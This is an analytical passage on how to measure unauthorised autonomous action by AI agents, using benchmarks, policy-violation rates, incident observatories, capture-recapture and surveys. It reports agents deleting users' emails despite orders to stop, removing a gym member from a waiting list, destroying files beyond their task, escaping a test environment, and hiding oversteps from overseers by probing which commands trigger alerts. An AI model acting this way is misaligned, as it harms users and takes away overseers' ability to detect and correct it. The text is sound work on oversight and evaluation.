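An indicator underrepresents unauthorised autonomous action when it leaves out some of the actions that belong to the construct. Researchers may never test for a kind of action, such as an agent copying itself to another server. An action may also go unrecorded, as when an agent deletes an employee's notes and she assumes she misplaced them. Or an action may be recorded but left out of the published score. For example, a benchmark might mark a task as a success even though the log shows that the agent skipped a confirmation its operator required.

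To address these omissions, researchers have to write new tests for untested actions, search more widely for unrecorded ones, and change the scoring or read the logs to find violations in successful runs. None of these methods helps much with actions that an agent conceals well.

### Kinds of action that nobody tests

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compares existing benchmarks with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities, or behavioural tendencies. The team used an AI model to classify 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by which of these they test. On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact, and 31.2 percent tested unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate or improve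 itself, or carry out AI research. Five questions tested autonomy and 15 tested power-seeking.

The two large percentages are averages of each benchmark's own share, so a test with 790 questions counts as much as one with 115,700. Hallucination accounts for about 54 percent of all the questions, and unreliability for about 19 percent. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, because the classification treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Similarly, most of the roughly 800 questions on misalignment test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, which has little to do with whether a model stays within the limits its user sets.

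The zero counts need to be interpreted at least as carefully. Prandi and colleagues chose their benchmarks mainly from those that five large developers cited in public documents, and left out tests of coding and mathematics. All six benchmarks score a model's answers to questions. Such tests can include questions about evading oversight, but they don't put the model in a situation where it could do so, so a count near zero was almost inevitable.

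The AI classifier agreed well with experts on a sample of 597 questions (.75 for capabilities and .82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement). But if questions about evading oversight are extremely rare, the sample probably contained none and so could not show whether the classifier would recognise one.

Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that other safety tests exist, including confidential ones by outside organisations. *Measurement Without Validity* nevertheless cites their result as showing zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus", which is much more than six benchmarks can support. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that the general benchmarks developers cited most often in 2025 provide almost no evidence about unauthorised action. A high score on them is therefore no reason to expect an agent to stay within its authority.

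Tests of agents did exist, and many more have appeared since. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 of them, the earliest two from 2023. One of its risk categories, autonomy and control, covers self-replication, acquiring resources and resisting shutdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces results from the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests on tasks relevant to autonomous replication, where two models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at other steps. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) covers two of the empty categories directly. It breaks self-replication into steps such as retrieving a model's weights and copying files between machines, and distinguishes five aspects of monitoring evasion.

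The categories are no longer empty, but they may still be poorly tested. Li and colleagues found that the number of benchmarks in a category often overstates how thoroughly they test it. They also found that researchers test external dangers, such as harmful requests and hidden instructions, far more than dangers that arise within the agent. This imbalance matters here because an action directed by an attacker or user is not autonomous. For autonomous replication, Uuk and colleagues found only two studies to assess. Both covered systems from no later than mid-2025, and they gave conflicting evidence.

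A self-replication score also estimates a capability, namely what a model can do when a researcher sets the task. It does not measure whether the model would replicate itself unasked. The estimate also depends on how the researchers combine the steps. An agent that succeeds at each of five independent steps 80 percent of the time completes all five in only about 33 percent of attempts.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) claims that no earlier benchmark measured out-of-scope actions on benign tasks, meaning tasks that involve no attacker and that an agent can finish without exceeding its authority. In one example, a user asks for some tidying up, and three of four coding agents destroy an old configuration file.

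The designers of this benchmark noticed that stating the authorised scope in the prompt changes what the test measures, because an agent then only has to follow the statement and need not work out the limits from the task. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that in a suite of 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, removing the statement raised the rate of overeager actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 0.0 to 17.1 percent.

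The 0.0 percent figure may be a good estimate for operators who always write down their limits, as NIST, NSA and CISA advise. It doesn't cover the limits on authority that a reasonable principal would assume without stating, and many users rely on those. A test suite whose prompts state every limit will miss these unstated ones, however many scenarios it contains.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes limits that users assume but don't state. Its grader reads a coding agent's transcript, judges how far the agent went beyond what a reasonable user would think they had authorised, and scores the consequences separately. The grader is designed to ignore whether the agent was honest about its actions, so studying concealment requires another measure.

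### Violations inside successful runs

Many agent benchmarks report only whether the agent finished the task. If an agent deletes a customer record without asking and then finishes, it scores the same as one that asked first.

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) measured how much an ordinary completion rate leaves out. It gave web agents 375 business tasks in three applications and attached 3,057 policies, about eight per task. One policy might require the agent to get confirmation before deleting a record, and another might forbid a sales assistant from opening financial reports. The agents received the active policies at every step. Besides the ordinary completion rate, the paper reported "completion under policy", which counts a task only if the agent completed it without breaking any policy.

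| Agent | Completed | Completed under policy | Share of completions that broke a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 41% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 42% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 20% |
| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% | 38% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The averages give 1 − 15.0 ÷ 24.3 = 38 percent, which is the source of the claim that nearly 40 percent of successful web-agent tasks involved a violation. All three agents used GPT-4o, so the figure is poor evidence about the agents of 2026. It is much better evidence that many of the tasks counted in a completion rate can involve violations.

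Some violations in the 38 percent are not unauthorised autonomous actions. Some policies test whether an agent resists hidden instructions, and an agent that fails has followed an attacker's direction. Others require the agent to report an error, so it can violate them by doing nothing. The figure also misses some actions that do belong to the construct, because it covers only completed tasks and agents failed to complete about three quarters of the tasks they were given. It excludes, for example, an agent that oversteps by deleting the wrong record and then fails to finish the task. Levy and colleagues count such breaches in a separate "risk ratio", which divides violations of each type by the number of policies of that type.

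Levy and colleagues attribute WebVoyager's small gap to the agent seldom getting far enough for the policies to apply, though the gap makes it look like the most careful agent in the table. Agents also rarely triggered the policies most relevant to exceeding authority, which confine them to permitted areas and actions, even though these are the most common type (1,120 of 3,057). Levy and colleagues suspect that the situations these policies cover come late in long tasks. Judging the suite's coverage by its list of policies would therefore overestimate what was tested.

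The number of written rules also matters. Completion under policy fell from 18.2 percent on tasks with one active policy to 7.1 percent on tasks with five or more, while ordinary completion hardly changed. Agents may struggle to keep track of several rules, but each added rule is also another way to fail. An agent with an independent 10 percent chance of breaking each rule would break at least one in 10 percent of tasks with one rule and 41 percent of tasks with five.

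Averages can also hide violations. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks under the EU code's four systemic risks, including loss of control. They posed each item in four altered versions and one simulated work setting. When they counted only each model's worst result on each item, the 18 models' safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points.

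Part of that fall results from how the worst-case score is calculated. A model that responds safely 90 percent of the time, independently in each of five conditions, responds safely in all five only 59 percent of the time. Its score would drop 31 points, from an average of 90 to a worst-case score of 59, even if no item were especially difficult. The worst-case score is still the better choice for someone who cares about a single bad response.

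Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 people to explore their public dashboard. Twenty said they understood what a score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent. The participants were volunteers rating their own understanding, so the true numbers may be lower.

The most general remedy is to read the logs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should examine everything an agent received, did and produced. A pass/fail score leaves out most of this information. Coding agents get the same mark whether they fail because of a syntax error or by deleting a branch of the project. An agent that searches for a leaked answer, doesn't find it and then solves the problem properly gets the same mark as one that never looked.

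In a simulation of an airline's customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal success scores, but the logs showed that users could talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often. These violations were refunds or upgrades that users had asked for, so they were not autonomous actions. But a refund that the agent issued on its own initiative could be just as hard to detect from a success score.

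Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis would still be necessary with better benchmarks, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The web-agent suite supports this point, since it detects only breaches of policies that somebody thought to write. Kirgis and colleagues also argue that the steps an agent takes matter as well as the outcome. An evaluation has to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and dangerous steps on the way to a correct result are relevant to that prediction.

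The objection about reliability is harder to answer, because long logs require AI graders, which also make mistakes. When Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find faulty tasks in the airline benchmark, it caught 23 of the 25 that human reviewers had identified but also flagged 12 others. Extra flags might be acceptable in a search for rare oversteps, because people can check a few dozen false alarms. A missed deletion is worse, and the evaluators may never learn of it. The grader also needs the agent's full instructions to judge whether the agent exceeded them.

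### Incidents that reach no list

Only people with access to logs can use them, so the public relies on lists such as the AI Incident Database, whose editors collect reports of harm involving AI, for events in the wider world. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026 and places 11 of them in a group for agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. That group includes crimes that people committed with AI, so fewer than 11 concern unauthorised autonomous action. In one that does, an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite her commands to stop.

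Atherton warns readers not to treat the groups as measures of frequency. Many of the new entries concern Kosovo because he noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and then searched earlier local coverage. The email incident happened in February but entered the database months later, and several agent incidents from late July missed the cutoff. The count from public posts on X has a similar gap because it includes only what users chose to post.

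If two lists cover the same events, their overlap can give a rough estimate of how many events both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch carries marks.

Suppose that one list has 120 incidents, another has 80, and 24 appear on both. The first list contains 24 of the second list's 80 incidents, or 30 percent. If it also contains 30 percent of all incidents, there must be 120 ÷ 0.30 = 400 of them:

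estimated total = 120 × 80 ÷ 24 = 400

Together the lists contain 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different incidents, so the estimated total of 400 implies that 224 appear on neither. With only 24 incidents on both lists, chance alone makes the total uncertain, and its 95 percent range is roughly 280 to 520.

The calculation assumes that appearing on one list makes an incident no more likely to appear on the other. That is rarely true, because anyone compiling a list is more likely to notice a wiped database than a misplaced file. In the invented figures below, 640 incidents produce exactly the same lists.

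| | True number | On first list | On second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic incidents | 40 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Mundane incidents | 600 | 90 | 60 | 9 |
| All incidents | 640 | 120 | 80 | 24 |

The dramatic incidents make up a sixteenth of the total but well over half of the overlap. A large overlap suggests that the lists are nearly complete, so the formula gives 400 when the true number is 640. An analyst who separated the two groups first would get 30 × 20 ÷ 15 = 40 and 90 × 60 ÷ 9 = 600, which add up to the true number. Real incidents are harder to separate into groups, and some bias usually remains within each group.

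Lists copied from each other or drawn from the same newspapers also overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate is too high when analysts fail to recognise that two entries describe the same event. If they missed six of the 24 matches because the lists used different names, they would estimate 120 × 80 ÷ 18 = 533. A public database and a confidential register of companies' own reports would make a better pair than two lists based on news stories, if somebody could match the entries.

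Capture-recapture estimates how many incidents are missing from both lists, but only among those that had some chance of being listed. Whichever lists are chosen, the estimate leaves out actions that an agent hid successfully. If there had been another 1,000 actions that left no trace anyone could find, the lists would still have 120 and 80 entries with 24 in common, and the estimate would still be 400.

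### When agents conceal what they do

Ordinary under-reporting is easier to handle if people miss about the same share of cases over time, because a doubling in recorded cases then still indicates a doubling in actual cases. Concealment removes this regularity because the share missed depends on the agents' behaviour.

Suppose agents overstep 400 times in a year, 200 times openly and 200 times while hiding it. Overseers notice half of the open cases and 2 percent of the concealed ones, so the record contains 100 open cases and 4 concealed cases. Concealed cases make up half of all cases but only about 4 percent of the record, and someone who studied only the record would conclude that agents rarely hide it when they overstep.

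The next year, agents again overstep 400 times but conceal 300 of the cases. Overseers record 50 open cases and 6 concealed ones, so the total falls from 104 to 56 even though agents overstep as often as before. The total would also have fallen to about 56 if agents had overstepped only 216 times, half of them openly. The 46 percent fall could therefore reflect either far less misconduct or the same amount better hidden.

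The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that when models show behaviours relevant to loss of control, they "typically fail in basic ways or are detected". That may well be right for the laboratory cases it reviews, where researchers can inspect everything a model did. The same conclusion about deployed systems would have much less support, because the evidence could not include successes that nobody detected. Uuk and colleagues regard monitoring as necessary but insufficient for the most severe scenarios, because people may be unable to detect such incidents after deployment or trace them to a system.

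An organisation can measure part of what it misses by planting concealed violations in its logs. If reviewers find 20 of 50 planted cases, they catch about 40 percent of violations hidden in those ways. This figure does not cover methods of hiding that the planters never thought of. Reading a random sample of logs in full also helps, because dull cases are as likely to be selected as dramatic ones, but it cannot reveal actions that the agent kept out of the logs.

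### Visible precursors

Developers may not need to catch every concealed action if they can watch for earlier warning signs. An agent that will later hide its actions well may first make clumsy attempts. It might try to open its own activity log and fail, test which commands trigger an alert, or give a false account that the next line of the log contradicts. Developers can see these precursors, and can easily count blocked attempts. If the precursors become more common per session, developers have a reason to look more closely before agents become skilled at hiding their actions.

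Developers who use precursors to measure concealed misconduct, however, must assume that the relation between the two stays stable as systems change. Suppose that agents currently make three visible failed attempts for every successful concealed action. Then 300 recorded failures imply 100 concealed actions. If a more capable model fails only once for every two successes, 100 recorded failures imply 200 concealed actions, so the indicator falls by two thirds while misconduct doubles.

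Using visible precursors to warn of concealed misconduct requires a weaker assumption than using them to measure it. The precursors must usually increase before concealed misconduct does, but the ratio between the two can vary. This assumption can still fail if a new model is skilled enough to conceal misconduct from the start, or if developers train a model to stop making visible attempts without changing what led to them.

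*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* orders its five aspects of monitoring evasion by how directly each engages with the control mechanism, from passively perceiving oversight to actively dismantling it. The early aspects are natural candidates for precursors, but showing that models develop the aspects in that order would require separate evidence.

Researchers could look for such evidence in test environments where they record every action by independent means. They would check whether models with more visible precursors also take more concealed actions, and whether this relation holds for both older and newer models. Until then, an increase in precursors per session is a good reason to investigate, but a decrease is weak evidence that agents have become more obedient.

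## Construct-irrelevant variance: what moves an indicator for other reasons

Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in an indicator that is unrelated to the construct. In a mathematics exam full of long word problems, a pupil who reads slowly may get a lower mark than an equally good mathematician who reads fast. An indicator of unauthorised autonomous action has the same fault if it rises or falls while agents behave as before.

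### The parts of an incident count

Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes a personal AI agent that wanted to get its user, an Australian gym member, into a popular morning class. The agent removed another member from the waiting list, apparently without its user's knowledge. Several things had to happen before this could become an entry in a list of incidents. Somebody had to let an agent handle gym bookings, the agent had to overstep, and the user had to notice and post about it. The people who keep the list then had to find the post and accept it. With these steps separated, the product of sessions, overstepping rate and share reported becomes:

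count = exposure × propensity × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported × classifier sensitivity + false positives

Propensity here means the chance of an overstep per session. The classifier is the person or system, often an AI model, that sorts the reports. Its sensitivity is the share of genuine reported cases that it accepts, and false positives are reports it accepts but should have rejected.

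Which of these terms are irrelevant depends on the claim. Exposure is irrelevant to a claim about propensity, but it is part of the construct for a claim about prevalence, because more use means more oversteps. The last four terms are irrelevant to both claims. Modest changes compound because the factors multiply. If use, noticing and reporting each rise by 30 percent, the number of genuine cases in the count rises by about 120 percent.

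A count of incidents can depend mostly on how they are reported, even when specialists compile it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 24 of them in public documents: 21 in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and three in an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more about its models' misconduct contributes more entries, so these figures are not evidence that Anthropic's agents overstep seven times as often as OpenAI's. Another 18 cases came from METR's own tests, where staff had found more than 100 instances of cheating and picked the most interesting. If they had included them all, the list would be almost three times as long.

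### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, documented each stage of their count in enough detail to apply the formula. They searched the social network X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain either a word suggesting scheming or an expression of shock or fear, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts.

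A cheap AI model, instructed to keep borderline posts, discarded 94.6 percent of the posts and left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and scored the strength and credibility of the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

There were 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase between two periods of equal length. Meanwhile, the number of posts that passed screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the number that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Statistical tests on the daily figures indicate that the rise in incidents is extremely unlikely to be due to chance. However, they cannot identify its cause, because a surge in posting would produce the same test results as a surge in misconduct. The news site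 Common Dreams nevertheless presented the result as AI systems misbehaving "nearly five times as often" as in October. That is a claim about a rate, which the study could not calculate because it did not have the total number of sessions.

Merging posts about the same event affects the trend as well as the total. One story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails despite orders to stop, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts in 17 days, which without merging would have looked like a rise in the number of events.

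The merging procedure makes errors in both directions. The software could combine two groups of posts if they named the same product and the same type of action within 60 days and used somewhat similar words. As more agents delete files, more unrelated deletions meet this test, so false merges would tend to slow the count's growth. But a manual check split five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents, although two of them reported the same database deletion and two others the same wiped codebase. Such follow-up stories add incidents to months in which nothing new happened. The known errors, however, involve only a handful of cases, too few to account for a rise of 254.

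### What the baselines rule out

There were 319 incidents in the last month. There would have been about 111 if incidents had grown at the same rate as the screened posts, and about 82 if they had grown at the same rate as negative posts about AI. The rise therefore cannot be explained only by more talk about scheming or more complaints about AI on X.

Both baselines, however, cover many more people than could report an incident. Anyone can complain about a chatbot, but only someone who let an agent work on their computer can report that it wiped a folder. Between the first and last months, screened posts increased by 22,290 and incidents by 254, about 1 percent as many. The number of agent users and their willingness to post could therefore both have grown greatly without visibly changing either baseline.

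There are good reasons to think they became more numerous. OpenClaw, a free framework for running personal agents, came out in November 2025, and during the study several companies released models better suited to long independent tasks. The invented figures below reproduce the observed counts while assuming a constant propensity and, for simplicity, almost no false positives.

| | First month | Last month |
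|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 2,000,000 | 4,900,000 |
| Sessions with an overstep | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Oversteps that users notice | 40% | 40% |
| Noticed oversteps that users post with evidence | 10% | 20% |
| Posted cases that the classifier accepts | 80% | 80% |
| Genuine cases counted | 64 | 314 |
| False positives | 1 | 5 |
| Count | 65 | 319 |

The count would grow 4.9-fold if agent use grew 2.45-fold and posting doubled, with propensity unchanged (2.45 × 2 = 4.9). It would also grow 4.9-fold if use grew 3.5-fold, posting doubled and propensity fell by 30 percent, or if propensity alone rose 4.9-fold.

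Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use, changed reporting habits and changed propensity among the possible causes, and accept that their method cannot reliably track propensity. They suggest that it can indicate rises and falls in prevalence, but even this weaker claim requires users to notice and post about oversteps at stable rates. In the table, the true number of oversteps rises 2.45-fold, so someone who took the count as an indicator of prevalence would overestimate the growth by a factor of two. It is doubtful that the rates were stable in a period when one story about deleted emails drew more than a hundred posts, because users learn from such stories what to look for and that other people will want to read about it.

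A better baseline would be the same users' posts with screenshots of ordinary agent faults, such as a program that no longer runs, because these depend on agent use and posting habits in much the same way. If those posts had also risen 4.9-fold, propensity would explain little of the increase. If they had risen only twofold, the case for a change in agents' behaviour would be much stronger.

The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. The OECD runs an automated monitor of news about AI incidents, and notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. These data could be used to report either a rise or a fall, but neither would reveal much about how AI systems behave. The number of incident stories depends on how much journalists write about AI, and their share falls whenever journalists write more about other AI topics, such as AI companies'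 stock prices.

### The doubling of July 2026

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. In late August 2026, newspapers carried headlines such as The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The Centre had recorded 306 incidents in July and 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The Insider's *ИИ-модели все чаще выходят из-под контроля пользователей* gives 338 for the 30 days from 9 July to 7 August. Dividing each count by the number of days it covers puts it on the same scale as the study's figures.

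| Period | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 9 July to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

If the observatory still uses the study's method, July's "doubling" only brought the count back to its late-winter level, so there is a sharp rise when measured from June but none when measured from March. The fall between March and June got much less attention but is just as hard to interpret, and it does not establish that agents became better behaved in spring.

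Publicity did increase in July. The Insider mentions an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment that month and broke into another company's systems. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a 6 August post by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, says that several such cases had surfaced in the preceding weeks. News like this gives users a reason to look through their own agents' activity and post what they find. The two July figures fit that explanation. Replacing the first eight days of July with the first seven of August added 32 incidents, so cases were arriving faster after the news. This is only suggestive, because cases would also have arrived faster if more people had started using agents or if a new model had behaved worse.

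The OECD's monitor then logged news coverage of the July figure as an AI incident in its own right, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, with an AI-generated note that the article described real harms. Anyone who treated a rise in the OECD's numbers as separate confirmation of the observatory's would be counting some of the same cases twice.

The channel affects the level of a count as well as its trend. The 148 entries that Atherton describes cover AI harms of every kind over three months. The observatory recorded twice as many in July alone for a much narrower category, because people post far more agent mishaps on X than journalists report.

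### Cases at the threshold

Of the 698 incidents in the study, 516 scored 5, the lowest score that qualifies. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. The study would have reported 182 incidents with a minimum score of 6, and only 30 with a minimum of 7.

Under the team's rubric, a post scores 5 when it contains clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert and a mundane explanation is less plausible. The post must also have at least one weakness: partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubtful credibility. Nearly three quarters of the incidents have at least one of these weaknesses. That is a reason for caution about the total, although a sensibly placed threshold need not distort a trend.

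The number of posts scoring 5 or more can change because users document incidents differently, even if agents behave the same way. Each score from 8 down to 5 has several times as many cases as the score above it, so there are probably more posts at 4 than at 5. The difference between a 4 and a 5 in the rubric is largely whether the evidence is complete and the context clear, and both depend on the person who posts. Suppose that in some month 65 posts score 5 or more and 400 score 4. If users begin to attach fuller screenshots and a quarter of the 4s become 5s, the count rises from 65 to 165. Posts without a transcript also score 0 under the scoring instructions, so the count would rise if more users attached one.

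Some evidence counts against this explanation. Eastern Eye reports that the observatory classified a growing proportion of incidents as higher severity because of the degree of deception or misalignment. If marginal posts accounted for all the growth, that proportion should have fallen. This makes drift at the threshold less likely to be the main cause, but it is not decisive, because better screenshots could also raise some scores from 5 to 6. Monthly counts for each score would help to settle the matter.

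A change of scoring model could also move posts across the threshold. It cannot explain the 4.9-fold rise, because the same model scored every month's posts. But an observatory that runs for years will eventually have to replace its model. It can then score a few thousand old posts with both the old and new models and adjust for the difference.

### False positives among rare cases

The classifier had to find a few hundred cases among 183,420 posts, so false alarms could inflate its total just as they tripled the violation rate in the invented release test. If 0.3 percent of the screened posts, or about 550, show a genuine case, a classifier with 80 percent sensitivity flags 440 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.25 percent of the other 182,870 posts, it adds 457 false alarms. The total is then about 897, almost the same as the 895 in the study, and only 49 percent of the flagged posts are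 genuine.

Other assumptions give the same total. The table keeps sensitivity at 80 percent and varies the rest.

| Screened posts that are genuine | Other posts wrongly flagged | Genuine posts flagged | False alarms | Total flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55% | 0.05% | 807 | 91 | 898 | 90% |
| 0.30% | 0.25% | 440 | 457 | 897 | 49% |
| 0.10% | 0.41% | 147 | 751 | 898 | 16% |

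All three classifiers reject more than 99.5 percent of the posts they should reject, but the share of genuine cases among the posts they accept ranges from 16 to 90 percent.

A constant false-positive rate of 0.25 percent would have produced about 78 false alarms in the first month, when the total count was 65 incidents. Even if some of the false alarms were duplicate posts, almost none of the 65 incidents would have been genuine. If the rate averaged 0.25 percent, it must have been lower at the start and higher at the end.

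If the false-alarm rate were constant, false alarms would increase only as fast as the number of screened posts, so the count would understate the growth in genuine cases. At a rate of 0.1 percent, for example, about 31 of the first 65 incidents and 53 of the last 319 would be false, ignoring duplicates. Genuine cases would then have risen nearly eightfold, from 34 to 266. False alarms can therefore have exaggerated the trend only if the classifier's false-alarm rate rose over time.

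That could happen without any change to the classifier. Posts that show an agent doing something destructive by mistake are especially hard to judge, and their number grows as more people use agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that separating scheming from malfunction is perhaps the most fundamental problem in interpreting their data.

Whether an incident is a false alarm also depends on the construct. The wiped drive, if it was a mundane error, is a false positive for scheming but a true positive for unauthorised action. The reverse also occurs. The 698 incidents include ChatGPT reinforcing a user's paranoid delusions and the chatbot Grok denying it had written certain posts. Both may be serious, but neither is a clear case of a system exceeding its authority. Anyone using the list to measure unauthorised action would have to sort it again, and its positive predictive value could be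 higher or lower than for scheming.

### What agreement between raters can settle

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested their scoring on 52 posts, each scored by two experts. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus, the best result among nine models. This is reasonable evidence that the model scores posts roughly as an expert would, but it cannot show which row of the table above is closest to the truth.

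The most obvious problem is that 52 posts are too few to measure a low false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.25 percent, they would produce a false alarm only about one time in eight, even if all 52 were irrelevant. A perfect result on all 52 would be compatible with a rate of more than 5 percent. The full study sets a far tighter limit, since it flagged 895 of 183,420 posts and the rate therefore cannot have exceeded 0.49 percent. The 52 posts were also selected deliberately and included examples of each behaviour the team was looking for, whereas genuine cases were far rarer among the screened posts.

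Weighted kappa also gives little weight to the errors that matter most here. The version in the study penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing a 1 with a 7 counts 36 times as much as confusing a 4 with a 5. Yet a one-point difference at the threshold decides whether a post counts as an incident. A model could therefore score well by separating obvious incidents from obvious non-incidents, while often disagreeing with the experts about which posts qualify.

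The model did about as well as another expert would have, even though its agreement figure was 0.77 and the experts' was 0.70. The experts' figure compares one person with another, while the model's compares it with the average of two people, which contains less random error. A third expert exactly as reliable as the first two would be expected to agree with their average at about 0.76. Even this comparison slightly favours the model, because the researchers picked the best of nine models on the same posts they used to measure its agreement.

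Opus 4.6 was also very consistent when it scored the same post three times. This removes one source of noise from the count, but it doesn't rule out the model misreading a certain kind of post the same way every time. The model and the experts also judged only the post, so if the user had given permission earlier in the conversation, outside the screenshot, they might all give an authorised action a score of 6.

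A pilot study for another incident tracker found lower agreement between experts. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently classified 10 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their weighted kappa was 0.56 for the risk level under EU law and only 0.31 for the severity of harm. When reviewers agree this little with each other, matching them is a low standard for a model.

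The wording of the instructions made a large difference in the MIT pilot. With the original instructions, four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers' consensus on EU risk level less than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Opus 4.6 matched the level of agreement between the reviewers. An observatory that clarified its instructions mid-year could therefore cause a jump in its count. The MIT researchers warn that ten incidents are too few for precise figures. Because they developed the clarifications on the same ten, they plan to test them on others.

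A more direct way to check the 698 would be to have people investigate a random 200 of the 895 flagged posts, if possible by contacting the users. If half were genuine, the estimated positive predictive value would be 50 percent, give or take about seven points. Separate samples from the first and last months would show whether the false-positive share had changed. Missed cases are harder to estimate. In the example with 550 genuine cases, the 110 that the classifier misses are among more than 182,000 unflagged posts, and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts would probably contain one or none. Reviewers would do better to concentrate on posts that scored 3 or 4.

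### Surveys of companies

Survey results also depend on much besides agents' behaviour. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Labs, part of the security company Salt Security. Of the respondents, 49.8 percent said they had confirmed or suspected an action by an agent in the past 12 months that "wasn't intended, expected, or authorized". IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* covers a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence Security, another security company. Of 202 IT and security leaders at organisations deploying or evaluating agents, 65 percent said an agent had acted outside its intended scope.

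Chance alone would rarely produce a 15-point gap in samples of this size. But the two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that agents behaved worse at the second group of companies.

The Salt question is much broader than one about confirmed unauthorised actions, because a respondent can answer yes on suspicion alone and the action need only have been unexpected. An agent that picks an unusual but permitted supplier has done something unexpected without exceeding its authority. ITPro omits both alternatives in its opening sentence and reports that half of enterprises have had to deal with unauthorised actions.

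Another question in the same survey suggests how much "suspected" can add. In that question, 33 percent of respondents had found an unapproved or misconfigured MCP server, which connects AI agents to tools and data, while 54 percent had confirmed or suspected one. If suspicion inflated the question about agents in the same proportion, the 49.8 percent would fall to about 30 percent, before removing actions that were merely unexpected. The proportion may well differ for agents' actions, and suspicion could account for an even larger share there, because only 12.5 percent of respondents said they could consistently trace everything an agent did.

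Better tracing could also raise the figure. A company that installs a good monitoring system may discover oversteps it had not suspected, and change its answer from no to yes even as its control over its agents improves.

Both sponsors sell security products, and a high figure helps to sell them, so their choices about wording and whom to ask deserve a close look, especially where the wording is broad. Their commercial interest doesn't make the figures false, and companies with security problems may know the most about them. IT Brew quotes the Cequence report as tracing "the 65% incident rate" to agents with more access than they need. However, the 65 percent is a share of companies, and a survey at one point in time cannot establish that excessive access caused the incidents. Only 29.2 percent of the companies in that 65 percent, or about 19 percent of the whole sample, reported a measurable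 impact, such as lost money or exposed data.

Even with perfect wording and a neutral sponsor, the share of companies with an incident would depend heavily on how many agents each company runs. If each agent has a probability p of at least one unauthorised action in a year, and a company has n agents that act independently, then:

chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the results for a 1 percent yearly chance per agent.

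| Agents per company | Companies with at least one incident |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 70 | 50.5% |
| 105 | 65.2% |

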